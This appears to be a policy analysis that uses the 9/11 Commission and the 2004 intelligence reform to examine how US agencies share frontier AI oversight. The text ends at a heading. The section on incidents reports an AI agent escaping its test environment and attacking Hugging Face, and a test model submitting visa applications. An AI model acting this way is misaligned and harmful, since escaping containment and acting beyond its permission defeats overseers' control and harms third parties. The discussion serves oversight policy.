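# Lessons from post-9/11 intelligence reform for dividing frontier AI oversight among agencies

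## What the 9/11 Commission found and what Congress changed

On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers from the Islamist group al Qaeda seized four airliners and killed 2,977 people in New York, at the Pentagon and in Pennsylvania. Several United States agencies each had part of a warning, but nobody had put the parts together. In December 2004, after two official inquiries, Congress reorganized the country's intelligence agencies so that such information would be combined.

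Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises a similar problem. A small number of companies make these models, and several overseers are responsible for watching them. An overseer is any body with a duty to watch an activity for failures, whether an agency, a legislative committee, an inspector or an evaluator. In October 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, whose office dates from the 2004 reform, took charge of the federal AI task force. The record of that reform is therefore both evidence about how to divide AI oversight and the history of one of the offices now doing it.

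### The intelligence agencies before the reform

The intelligence community is the group of US agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (Zelikow, 2012) dates the phrase to 1952. Philip Zelikow, a historian, directed the 9/11 Commission's staff and drafted its proposal for a new intelligence director, so he took part in the events he describes.

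*How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganizing the government in the 9/11 Commission's July 2004 report, describes an intelligence community of 15 agencies or parts of agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruited human sources abroad and analyzed intelligence of every kind. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted communications. Two other agencies ran the spy satellites and analyzed their images. Both were part of the Defense Department, as was the NSA. The armed services, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and the State, Treasury and Energy Departments had their own intelligence units.

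The Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA, managed the intelligence community, and served as the president's chief intelligence adviser. The Commission concluded that no recent director had done all three jobs well, and that management of the community usually suffered. Part of the reason was that the director lacked power. He combined the agencies' budget requests into one program, but Congress hid most of the money in the defense budget to keep the totals secret, and the Secretary of Defense passed the funds for the satellite and interception agencies directly to them. The director also could not dismiss the heads of those agencies. Zelikow calls the arrangement "Pentagon-centered" and guesses, based only on experience, that at least 85 percent of the Cold War intelligence effort served defense purposes.

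A second division, between foreign intelligence and domestic law enforcement, meant that a plot that began overseas and ended in an American city passed from one set of agencies, rules and habits to another. Law and custom kept the head of the CIA from having a clear role inside the United States, where the FBI worked mainly to build criminal cases. Officials called the restrictions separating intelligence from criminal investigation "the wall". Michael Hayden, Michael McConnell and John Negroponte, three of the first leaders of the reformed system, wrote with Edward Wittenstein in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* in 2024 that the wall discouraged the FBI from collecting intelligence that prosecutors could not use in court.

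### The Commission's diagnosis

The intelligence committees of the House and Senate finished the first inquiry in December 2002. It looked mostly at the intelligence agencies, and its leading recommendation was a director of national intelligence separate from the CIA. By then Congress had created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission, and given it a wider mandate. It was to give a full account of the attacks, including how well the government had prepared and responded, and to recommend ways to prevent another. The Commission was a small, temporary federal agency independent of Congress and the president. Its members, five Republicans and five Democrats, presented their report without dissent.

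The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Thomas Kean, the chairman, emphasized the first when he presented the report, calling the attacks "above all, a failure of imagination" (Los Angeles Times, *9/11 Report Assails Failures*). Officials had not seriously considered that terrorists might use airliners as weapons, although there had been intelligence warnings about the possibility for years.

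The 9/11 Commission, however, argued for reorganization mainly on management grounds. Public debate after the attacks had been about agencies' failures to share information, which the commission called symptoms of a deeper fault. The commissioners wrote that "responsibility and accountability were diffuse." In each case they had studied, including the loss of two future hijackers' trail in Southeast Asia in January 2000, no one was firmly in charge and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks across agencies, track progress and take obstacles to someone who could remove them.

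They also distinguished cooperation from joint action. When agencies cooperate, one of them defines the problem and asks the others for help; when they act jointly, they define the problem together from the start. By this standard the agencies had cooperated some of the time and acted jointly hardly at all. The commissioners' name for what was missing was "unity of effort", and it runs through the five organizational recommendations of July 2004:

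- a National Counterterrorism Center, to join intelligence and operational planning against Islamist terrorists, foreign and domestic;
- a National Intelligence Director, to unify the intelligence community;
- a network for sharing information across the boundaries between agencies and levels of government;
- stronger and more unified oversight by Congress;
- a stronger FBI and stronger homeland defenses.

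The Commission illustrated the center's work with a hypothetical case close to the real one. The NSA learns that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. Analysts at the center, on loan from several agencies, work out who the suspect is and where he may go next. The center then draws up a plan that assigns overseas tasks to the CIA, entry points to Homeland Security and domestic work to the FBI. It follows the case, changes the plan as facts come in and combines the results into a warning. The agencies still carry out the operations, and an agency head who objects to an assignment can appeal to the National Security Council and the president.

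The proposed director would receive the national intelligence budget, move money between agencies, put forward nominees to lead them, and set common standards for staff and information systems. The director would work from the Executive Office of the President with a staff of several hundred. This idea was much older than the attacks. A presidential advisory board raised the possibility in 1961 that the government might have to separate the community's manager from the CIA, and a White House budget study suggested a "director of national intelligence" in 1971. Zelikow concedes that the proposal had "the value of also being a preexisting solution". The attacks may have exposed an old fault, so the proposal's age does not count against it. But the two main proposals rest on different evidence. The counterterrorism center was a direct response to the way agencies had lost track of the hijackers,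 while the director was a response to decades of complaints about budgets and management as well as to the attacks.

The Commission criticized the duplication of terrorism analysis across agencies. By 2004 the CIA housed two separate centers for this work, the Defense Department and the new Department of Homeland Security each had another, and the FBI was building its own capacity. The Commission objected that there were too few experienced analysts to staff them all. This objection leaves open whether five well-staffed units would detect more threats than one unit would. The Commission also acknowledged that its own remedy, a center with clear authority over counterterrorism, "may concentrate too much power in one place".

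### What Congress created, weakened and left out

The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004), which became law on December 17, 2004, replaced the old director with a Director of National Intelligence (DNI), supported by an Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The DNI heads the intelligence community, acts as the president's principal intelligence adviser, and oversees the National Intelligence Program, the community's common budget. The DNI kept the old director's jobs of heading the community and advising the president, but may not do the third job, running the CIA, or run any other intelligence agency.

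The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, published on August 31, 2026, is the latest official assessment of what became of the Commission's proposals. A bipartisan task force under Representatives Elise Stefanik and Josh Gottheimer led the review, which covers 22 years of results and records whether Congress adopted, changed or declined each of the main intelligence recommendations.

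The committee counts the recommendations for a DNI and a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) as adopted. President George W. Bush had already set up the NCTC by executive order in August 2004, building on an existing threat-analysis center, and the Act established it in law. The NCTC became the government's main organization for analyzing terrorism intelligence, except in purely domestic cases. It may also plan counterterrorism work and assign roles to other agencies, but it may not direct operations, a limit the Commission had also wanted. But Congress blurred the center's planning role and split its line of command. The NCTC's director reports to the DNI on intelligence and directly to the president on operational planning.

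The Act required the executive branch to build a secure "information sharing environment" and directed the DNI to promote information sharing within the intelligence community. It also strengthened intelligence work at the FBI. The commissioners had advised against creating a separate domestic intelligence agency, partly because it would have worsened the existing problems with sharing.

Congress departed most from the Commission's design on the DNI's power. The Act lets the DNI "develop and determine" the common intelligence budget, which is more than the old director could do, but the DNI only participates in the Defense Secretary's work on the separate military intelligence budgets. Transfers of staff between agencies may last up to two years and need procedures agreed with the department heads. Section 1018 limits all of these powers by requiring the president to ensure that the DNI does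 not "abrogate" the legal responsibilities of other departments. Hayden and his co-authors write in the CIA journal that a department head can invoke this clause to stall a transfer or other management action. Their complaint has some credibility because they held senior posts under the Act and broadly support it, and the journal's editors acknowledge that the issue has no contributions from critics.

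The law took this form mostly because of bargaining, which Zelikow observed at close range. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld fought to keep control of the intelligence agencies in his department, and Vice President Dick Cheney's office drafted the protective clause late in the process to satisfy him. Bush also rejected the Commission's proposal to publish the total intelligence budget. This affected control as well as openness, because secrecy was the reason the money was kept in the defense budget, under the control of the defense appropriators. Congress required publication from 2007 but did not move the money.

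The DNI's location changed because many Democrats would not accept an intelligence chief inside the White House, and the Act forbids it. American forces had failed to find the weapons of mass destruction that US intelligence had reported in Iraq, and these Democrats attributed the error to White House pressure on the analysts. Zelikow had told the Senate that a director placed in a new agency would need powers at least as strong as those the Commission proposed, or the office would become a bureaucratic "fifth wheel". Congress created the new agency but gave it weaker powers than the Commission had proposed.

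Congress did not adopt two other recommendations. The Commission wanted the Defense Department to take over the CIA's paramilitary operations because it thought the country could not afford two such forces. Both organizations objected, and Congress kept both forces and asked only for procedures to keep their operations from conflicting. The Commission also called Congress's oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed either a single joint committee or committees that would both authorize and fund the agencies. Neither house agreed. The Senate ended term limits for members of its intelligence committee, and the House set up a panel to link oversight with spending but disbanded it after four years. The House Intelligence Committee still wants oversight and spending brought closer together, which would increase its own influence.

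In the years after the attacks, states and large cities began opening fusion centers, which are state or local offices, supported by federal money, that gather and share threat information. They did so because local police might be the first to notice a plot and had few ways to exchange information with federal agencies. The information-sharing provisions of the 2004 Act made these offices part of a national system, and a law passed in August 2007 directed the Department of Homeland Security to support them. So while the reform tried to concentrate responsibility in Washington under a national director and a national counterterrorism center, more offices across the country were handling threat information.

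### Three ways that several overseers can behave

Redundancy means giving the same duty to more than one body so that one may catch what another misses. For example, two travellers with an early flight might each set an alarm, so that if one fails, the other wakes them both.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each body to do less because it expects another to act. For example, two people travelling together may each assume that the other has set an alarm, so neither sets one.

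A common-mode failure is a single fault that makes every overseer miss the same thing, just as one power cut stops two clocks plugged into the same socket.

The Commission largely attributed the failure in 2001 to diffuse responsibility, since many agencies had a part in the case but none had to see it through. Its solution was to have one named official decide what happens next and answer for that decision. The Iraq failure was different because analysts held too firmly to old assumptions about Iraq's intentions and played down evidence that did not fit. Clearer command does not by itself correct an assumption that everyone shares, and may spread that assumption faster.

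Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the House committee during its review that AI presents a challenge similar to the one the 9/11 Commission described, with technology moving faster than institutions adapt. He added that private companies now hold the most important data. In 2001 much of the warning was already in government files, but an AI overseer may first have to obtain the information it needs. Those who favor a single lead fear that if several agencies share the duty, each will leave it to another to get the information and decide what to do, while those who favor overlap fear that a single office will miss something when nobody else is looking.

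## Which US agencies oversee frontier AI

As of December 2026, several US departments and White House offices share oversight of frontier AI, and nearly all of this oversight depends on the companies' consent. In June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a way of examining powerful models before their release. The Commerce Department, which the order mentions only as a body to consult, manages the reviews. In October Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of a task force that coordinates the federal effort.

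### What Executive Order 14409 assigns

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about hacking. The most capable models can find weaknesses in software and exploit them, which helps attackers and defenders alike. Section 2 directs agencies to protect their own systems and to help hospitals, banks and utilities do the same, and Section 3 deals with the models themselves.

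Section 3 gives its tasks jointly to the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the Director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the Director of CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks. They must consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, who both work in the White House, and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The three officials had 60 days, until August 1, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to models.

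The benchmark is a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes this determination, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and other defense officials. Commerce is not on that shorter list. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien interpret it to mean that the director decides which models count. On any of these readings, this is the clearest assignment in section 3, because one named official makes the decision.

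Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release, so a company that plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 30 and sell it to the public in November could give the government access as early as August 31. The order does not require the company to wait for the results or the agencies to act on them.

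The order names no lead among the three agencies, and readers have interpreted it differently. Rosen and O'Brien describe the benchmark as the joint work of all three. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a brief for members of Congress issued about five weeks after the signing, lists each of the order's tasks with the lead agency first. It puts the NSA first for the benchmark and a framework for access before release, and the Treasury first for a separate framework for disclosing models. The order contains only one framework, so the brief appears to name two leads for a single job.

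The order also provides no new money, so agencies must work within their existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmark would need and which organizations should do the technical work.

### What the order does not cover

The threshold measures only cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. Theo Bearman, one of the researchers whose comments Rosen and O'Brien collected, wanted the designation to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, Bearman warned, the government might not see those risks until they had materialized.

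The framework also omits models that a company never releases. AI companies usually use their best models internally long before the public can, and Joe O'Brien argued that they may increasingly keep some models internal, either because release is too dangerous or because the models are most valuable for the companies' own research. The framework lets a developer ask about any model under development, so an internal model could come to the government's attention. But the access window is counted from a planned release date, which a model kept internal doesn't have.

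Bearman also pointed out that the benchmarking involves only the government, with no evident role for independent evaluators, and that a short window may not allow firm conclusions. Outside evaluators who work with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in limited time. The agencies may also want to use the model during the same 30 days to strengthen their own defenses, which would compete with the testing for time and staff.

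Some of the overseers are also customers, as that second use shows. The order has CISA help local authorities and infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Three days later, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which tells the national security agencies to give their own staff wide access to the most advanced models. It also directs the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the DNI and the Director of the NSA to help companies secure their data centers and AI technology, possibly through joint testing. So the NSA has a role in the benchmark, decides which models are covered, helps protect them and belongs to a community that wants to use them. These roles may give its staff a better understanding of the models, but they also give the agency a reason to want the models soon.

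### How the reviews work in practice

The Commerce Department manages the government's reviews of AI models. By early October, the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report that relies on unnamed sources.

Within Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models. Curi names only the department, but CAISI is the office most likely to do the technical work. NIST was examining models well before the June order. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for making the tests public and did not cover every frontier company.

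Congress passed no law to create CAISI. The Commerce Department founded it in 2023, under President Joe Biden, as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. A future Commerce Secretary could therefore shrink it or give it other work without asking Congress to repeal anything. The June order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST only the right to advise. CAISI has several years' experience testing frontier models, but the order gives it no duty to test any of them, and it has access to the models because the companies agree to provide it.

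How Commerce and the NSA have divided the testing affects how many separate evaluations of a model the government gets. If CAISI and the NSA each examine the model with their own methods, it gets two. If Commerce only handles the arrangements while the NSA runs the one classified benchmark, it gets one, and a flaw in the benchmark would mislead everyone who relied on the score. The framework presumably settles this, but the administration had not published it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects how many overseers there are, since the United Kingdom has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute.

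There is disagreement about how voluntary the reviews are. Conner regards the arrangement as effectively licensing, but Section 3 rules out any reading that would authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Still, a company that sells to the government, or fears its displeasure, may find a request for early access hard to refuse. That would make refusals rarer than the text suggests, but it would not establish what a company must do after a bad result.

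### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the new task force in a social media post on October 4 and named it after "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report on the announcement, cites no statute or executive order behind the group. The task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on October 15.

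Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

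The membership only partly matches how the June order divides the work. Bessent's Treasury Department is one of the three agencies that share responsibility for section 3, and the NSA belongs to the intelligence community that Clayton heads. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, which manages the reviews, or from CISA.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Agence France-Presse, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The 120 days began when the charter was adopted, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so they end on February 12, 2027. At the first meeting, the members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with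 both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The study would cover more than the cyber threshold in the June order, but it would not require any agency to test for those risks.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders have divided the immediate work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the White House accord, a pledge that the heads of six companies made in September. Michael is building a system for AI companies to report incidents. Kupor told Curi that he would begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

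The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They promised stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier development. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court could enforce it. On December 3 the task force's chairs and company representatives set deadlines for four of its central goals. One deadline requires the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies also accepted deadlines for their internal safety controls. The deadlines make these promises easier to check, and the auditors could become another set of overseers, although the companies will choose and hire them.

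More self-regulation may follow. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen notes that Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such a body for American brokers. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the six companies if they define safety, choose the measurements and judge the results themselves, and proposes adding members from public-interest groups, government laboratories and businesses that use AI.

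Administration officials disagree about how much oversight there should be. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Michael and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, worry that regulation would slow the development of models or protect the leading companies from competition. Kupor opposes fixed legislation because he thinks the technology would soon make it obsolete. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and that later in October the task force was concentrating on existing law.

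Kupor also told Curi that the group might recommend that different federal agencies each regulate part of AI, though he thought it was too early to know. In one plausible version, bank regulators would handle AI in banking and energy regulators would handle AI in power grids. But both sectors might use the same general-purpose model, and a fault in that model would then be the responsibility of several agencies or of none in particular.

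### Who hears about incidents

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed similar breakouts. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

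These cases are the closest thing so far to a test of the current arrangements. In each, people with no official duty noticed the failure before the company made it public. The cases don't show that the agencies overlooked a warning they already held, as happened before September 11. The June order doesn't require AI companies to report incidents, so outside of state AI laws, a company could largely choose whom to tell and when.

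The task force has started to change this. In October its leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan reports that their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force has also put one named official, Michael, in charge of incident reporting, which neither the order nor the earlier agreements did. His reporting system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. On November 12 he described progress on national standards for reporting. He is also one of the officials most wary of regulation, and whether companies must report incidents or are only expected to will depend partly on him.

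Software flaws go through a separate channel, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Section 2 of the order told the Treasury to form in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse finds and confirms weaknesses in software, often with the help of AI, and coordinates the distribution of fixes. Participation is voluntary. When the Congressional Research Service examined the order in July, the Treasury had not specifically requested money in the 2027 budget to run the clearinghouse. If an AI agent escaped and broke into a bank through an unknown flaw, the clearinghouse would handle the flaw and Michael's system would handle the escape. An official would have to connect the two reports, but the order doesn't assign anyone to do so.

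Both channels may also suffer if the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapses. The act, which was due to expire in December 2026, protects businesses that exchange information about digital threats with one another and with the government, because some of the monitoring involved could otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. Without it, company lawyers could block the sharing, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The task force has discussed ways for banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. These operators would be reporting what an AI system did to them, but probably only the developer would know right away what the model was doing before the attack.

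### Who can stop a release, and who tells Congress

The order gives no agency the power to stop a release. If the NSA found that a model could disable a power grid, the director could designate the model as covered and the agencies could share their assessment with the developer, but the developer could still release it. Bearman asked for the framework to set out how companies should act on such findings before passing a model on.

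The administration has nevertheless intervened at least once, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to a Congressional Research Service brief. The brief suggests that Congress weigh this step against the order's voluntary approach, but it does not name the legal power behind the suspension. The case shows that the government can halt a model when senior officials want to, but does not establish which official should make that decision next time or what evidence would be enough.

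Existing law gives agencies some indirect ways to oversee frontier AI. The FTC can sue a company that deceives the public about the safety of its products. Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Kupor and other officials think that outside audits and reports to corporate boards will put pressure on companies by themselves, since a company that misleads investors about the audit findings could face serious trouble under securities law. All of these work mainly after a model has done harm or a company has made a false statement.

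The order does not require any report to Congress on the benchmark, the threshold or the results of the reviews. The NSA and the DNI must keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but it is uncertain whether reviewing a company's product counts as one, and Commerce answers to other committees. Bills that would make testing compulsory are still pending. Congress has acted in one narrower area. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defense law, required the Defense Secretary to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. Its members include the deputy secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee studies frontier AI but does not examine companies' models before release.

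The table shows each agency's role in the main duties as of early December 2026. A dash means that neither the June order nor the task force's reported work gives the agency a role in that duty.

| Duty | Treasury | NSA | CISA | Commerce | Task force | State of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the cyber benchmark | Shares | Shares | Shares | Advises | — | Overlap, with no named lead |
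| Decide what is a covered frontier model | — | Decides | Advises | — | — | One owner |
| Receive and review models before release | Shares design of framework | Shares design of framework | Shares design of framework | Manages reviews | — | Overlap; voluntary; division of testing not public |
| Test for dangers other than hacking | — | — | — | Possible if companies agree | Has asked for a study | Gap |
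| Examine models that companies never release | — | — | — | — | — | No owner |
| Collect software flaws and coordinate repairs | Leads | Advises | Advises | — | — | One lead; voluntary |
| Receive reports of AI incidents | — | — | — | — | Michael is building a system | One owner; system unfinished |
| Follow up the White House accord | — | — | — | — | Clayton and Cairncross | Joint owners; accord not binding |
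| Require a fix or stop a release | — | — | — | — | — | No owner, though the administration has suspended one model |
| Report to Congress on the reviews | — | — | — | — | — | No owner |

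## The case for putting one official in charge

Agencies share several duties in the oversight of frontier AI, and some duties are assigned to no one. People who want one official in charge consider this the most dangerous feature of the present arrangement. They cite as precedent the 9/11 Commission's account of how the government lost track of two hijackers more than a year before the attacks.

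The 9/11 Commission considered the agencies' failures to share information "the symptoms, not the disease". The underlying problem, in its view, was that nobody managed a case across agencies. If it was right, better databases and looser rules might not have been enough. The agencies could have exchanged everything they knew and still failed, because nobody had to read it all and decide what to do. The commissioners regularly asked witnesses "Who is the quarterback?", meaning the player who calls the play in American football. They also compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make sure they work as a team.

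### Two future hijackers

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were two of the five men who hijacked the airliner that struck the Pentagon. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on missed warnings, lists ten occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot, most of them involving these two men.

The NSA had the first lead in late 1999, when its analysts studied communications linked to men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Intelligence officials rightly suspected that Khalid and Nawaf might belong to "an operational cadre", but knew little else about them. The NSA's own database held enough to suggest that Nawaf was Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid's. Nobody searched it, because the NSA saw its job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA, and none asked. With Hazmi's full name, the State Department could have found that he had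 obtained a US visa in Jeddah on almost the same day as Khalid al Mihdhar.

In January 2000 the men travelled to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur that the CIA was following. The CIA learned that Mihdhar had a valid US visa but did not put him on a watchlist or tell the FBI. The men then flew to Bangkok. Officials there were told too late to pick them up on arrival, and the men disappeared into the city.

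On January 12 the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing, but the men had already scattered. US officials in Bangkok reported the loss the next day. On January 14 the unit head told his superiors that officials were still tracking the men, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anybody was. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on January 15. Mihdhar had a US visa, so the United States was a logical place to look for them, but nobody had alerted the FBI or the immigration service. In early March, officials in Bangkok sent a cable with Hazmi's full name and his flight to Los Angeles. The CIA overlooked it, and the Commission found no sign that the FBI received the information.

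The case became more important in October 2000, when al Qaeda bombed the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer, in Yemen. In January 2001 a source told the CIA that a major figure in the bombing, known as Khallad, had attended the Kuala Lumpur meeting with Mihdhar, but the CIA did not tell the FBI. In May, as threat reports increased, a CIA official reviewed old cables showing Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad's presence at the meeting, but he did not tell the FBI either. On June 11 CIA and FBI officials met the *Cole* investigators but failed to make sure that they received all the relevant information about Kuala Lumpur.

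By August the FBI, the agency with the power to find both men, knew they might be in the country. Poor information sharing alone therefore cannot explain why they were not found. The FBI did not recognize the importance of what it knew and gave the search too few resources and too little priority. Its acting director did not learn of the search until September 11.

### Who had the job

When the commissioners asked who had been responsible for managing the case, James Pavitt, the CIA's deputy director for operations, said that everyone involved had been. The local office, wherever the suspects had gone, led the work, and headquarters supported it. Pavitt also said that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center was responsible for managing all the parts. But Cofer Black, who directed the center, remembered the operation as one among many, interesting but "not heavy water yet". The head of the al Qaeda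 unit, one level down, did not think it was his job to direct what others did. The effort to follow the two men lapsed without anyone deciding to stop it, and managers at headquarters scarcely knew that it had.

In December 1998 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote in a memo about al Qaeda that "We are at war" and that he wanted no people or resources spared, either in the CIA or in the rest of the intelligence community. The director of the NSA thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies, since they themselves were already doing all they could. This is an unusually clear example of diffusion of responsibility, because the order was explicit and both agencies still thought it was meant for someone else.

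Other warnings in the summer of 2001 had no documented connection to Mihdhar and Hazmi. In July an FBI report from Arizona, now known as the Phoenix memo, described possible terrorist interest in flight training there. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behavior at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion. CIA staff briefed Tenet on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and he knew of the case weeks before the FBI's assistant director for counterterrorism did. Nobody considered the flight-school reports together with the search for the two men or the general warnings that al Qaeda was planning something big. Part of the reason, according to the 9/11 Commission, was that the Counterterrorist Center had never worked out how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon or what signs, such as flight training for large jets, would show them preparing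 to do so.

The commissioners were cautious about what better management would have achieved, and thought it unlikely that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi would by itself have stopped the attacks. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. Patient surveillance inside the United States might have led the FBI further into the plot, but it risked losing the suspects again. Thomas Kean, the chairman, has since been more confident, saying in remarks quoted by the House Intelligence Committee that most members felt the attack "would have been prevented" if the agencies had been talking to each other. Critics dispute whether organization caused the failure at all, and later attacks are a better test of that than a reconstruction of one case.

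### The argument in steps

Stated in general terms, the case for a lead official runs as follows:

1. Warnings about a danger that crosses agency boundaries arrive in parts, and different agencies hold the parts.
2. The parts have value only when someone joins them, because one part rarely looks urgent.
3. Agencies doing their separate jobs do not reliably join the parts. They wait for a request or assume that another agency is handling the matter.
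4. Some official therefore needs both the right to see everything and the duty to decide what happens next.

The events of 2000 and 2001 support the first and third steps well. The second step is slightly too strong, since Moussaoui's arrest might have justified a much bigger inquiry even if nobody had known about Mihdhar and Hazmi. The fourth has two requirements, and August 2001 shows why supporters of this view insist on both. Tenet knew about the Moussaoui case but had no authority over an FBI investigation. The FBI had authority over the search for the two hijackers, but its acting director didn't know about the search and so couldn't press it.

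The same chapter contains a counterexample to the fourth step. In the last weeks of December 1999, the agencies worked together without any new lead official. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, shared a great deal, and intelligence reached airport managers and local police who had not seen such material before. The 9/11 Commission attributed this partly to fear of computer failures at the turn of the millennium. Then Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda members, and a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. Every evening news program covered the arrests. A government can therefore mobilize without one person in charge if everybody knows about the same concrete danger. But the mobilization ended when the alarm passed. When Tenet and others tried to raise a new alarm in the summer of 2001, with nothing comparable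 in the news, the FBI's field offices barely reacted. Advocates of a lead official can fairly say that the government needs one for ordinary times, when no public scare forces agencies to cooperate.

Naming a lead agency is not enough either. The 9/11 Commission wrote that before the attacks the CIA was "plainly the lead agency confronting al Qaeda", and the FBI alone was responsible for gathering terrorism intelligence at home. Each had a clear area of responsibility, but neither managed the whole case. The commissioners therefore wanted the head of the new counterterrorism center to have a say in who ran the counterterrorism units of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense and State Departments. Without that say, they expected another office with "great nominal authority and little real power".

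The argument is also narrower than some who use it suppose. It shows that each case needs a manager who can work across agencies, but not that one person should manage every case, let alone that only one agency should look for warnings.

### A lead official for AI

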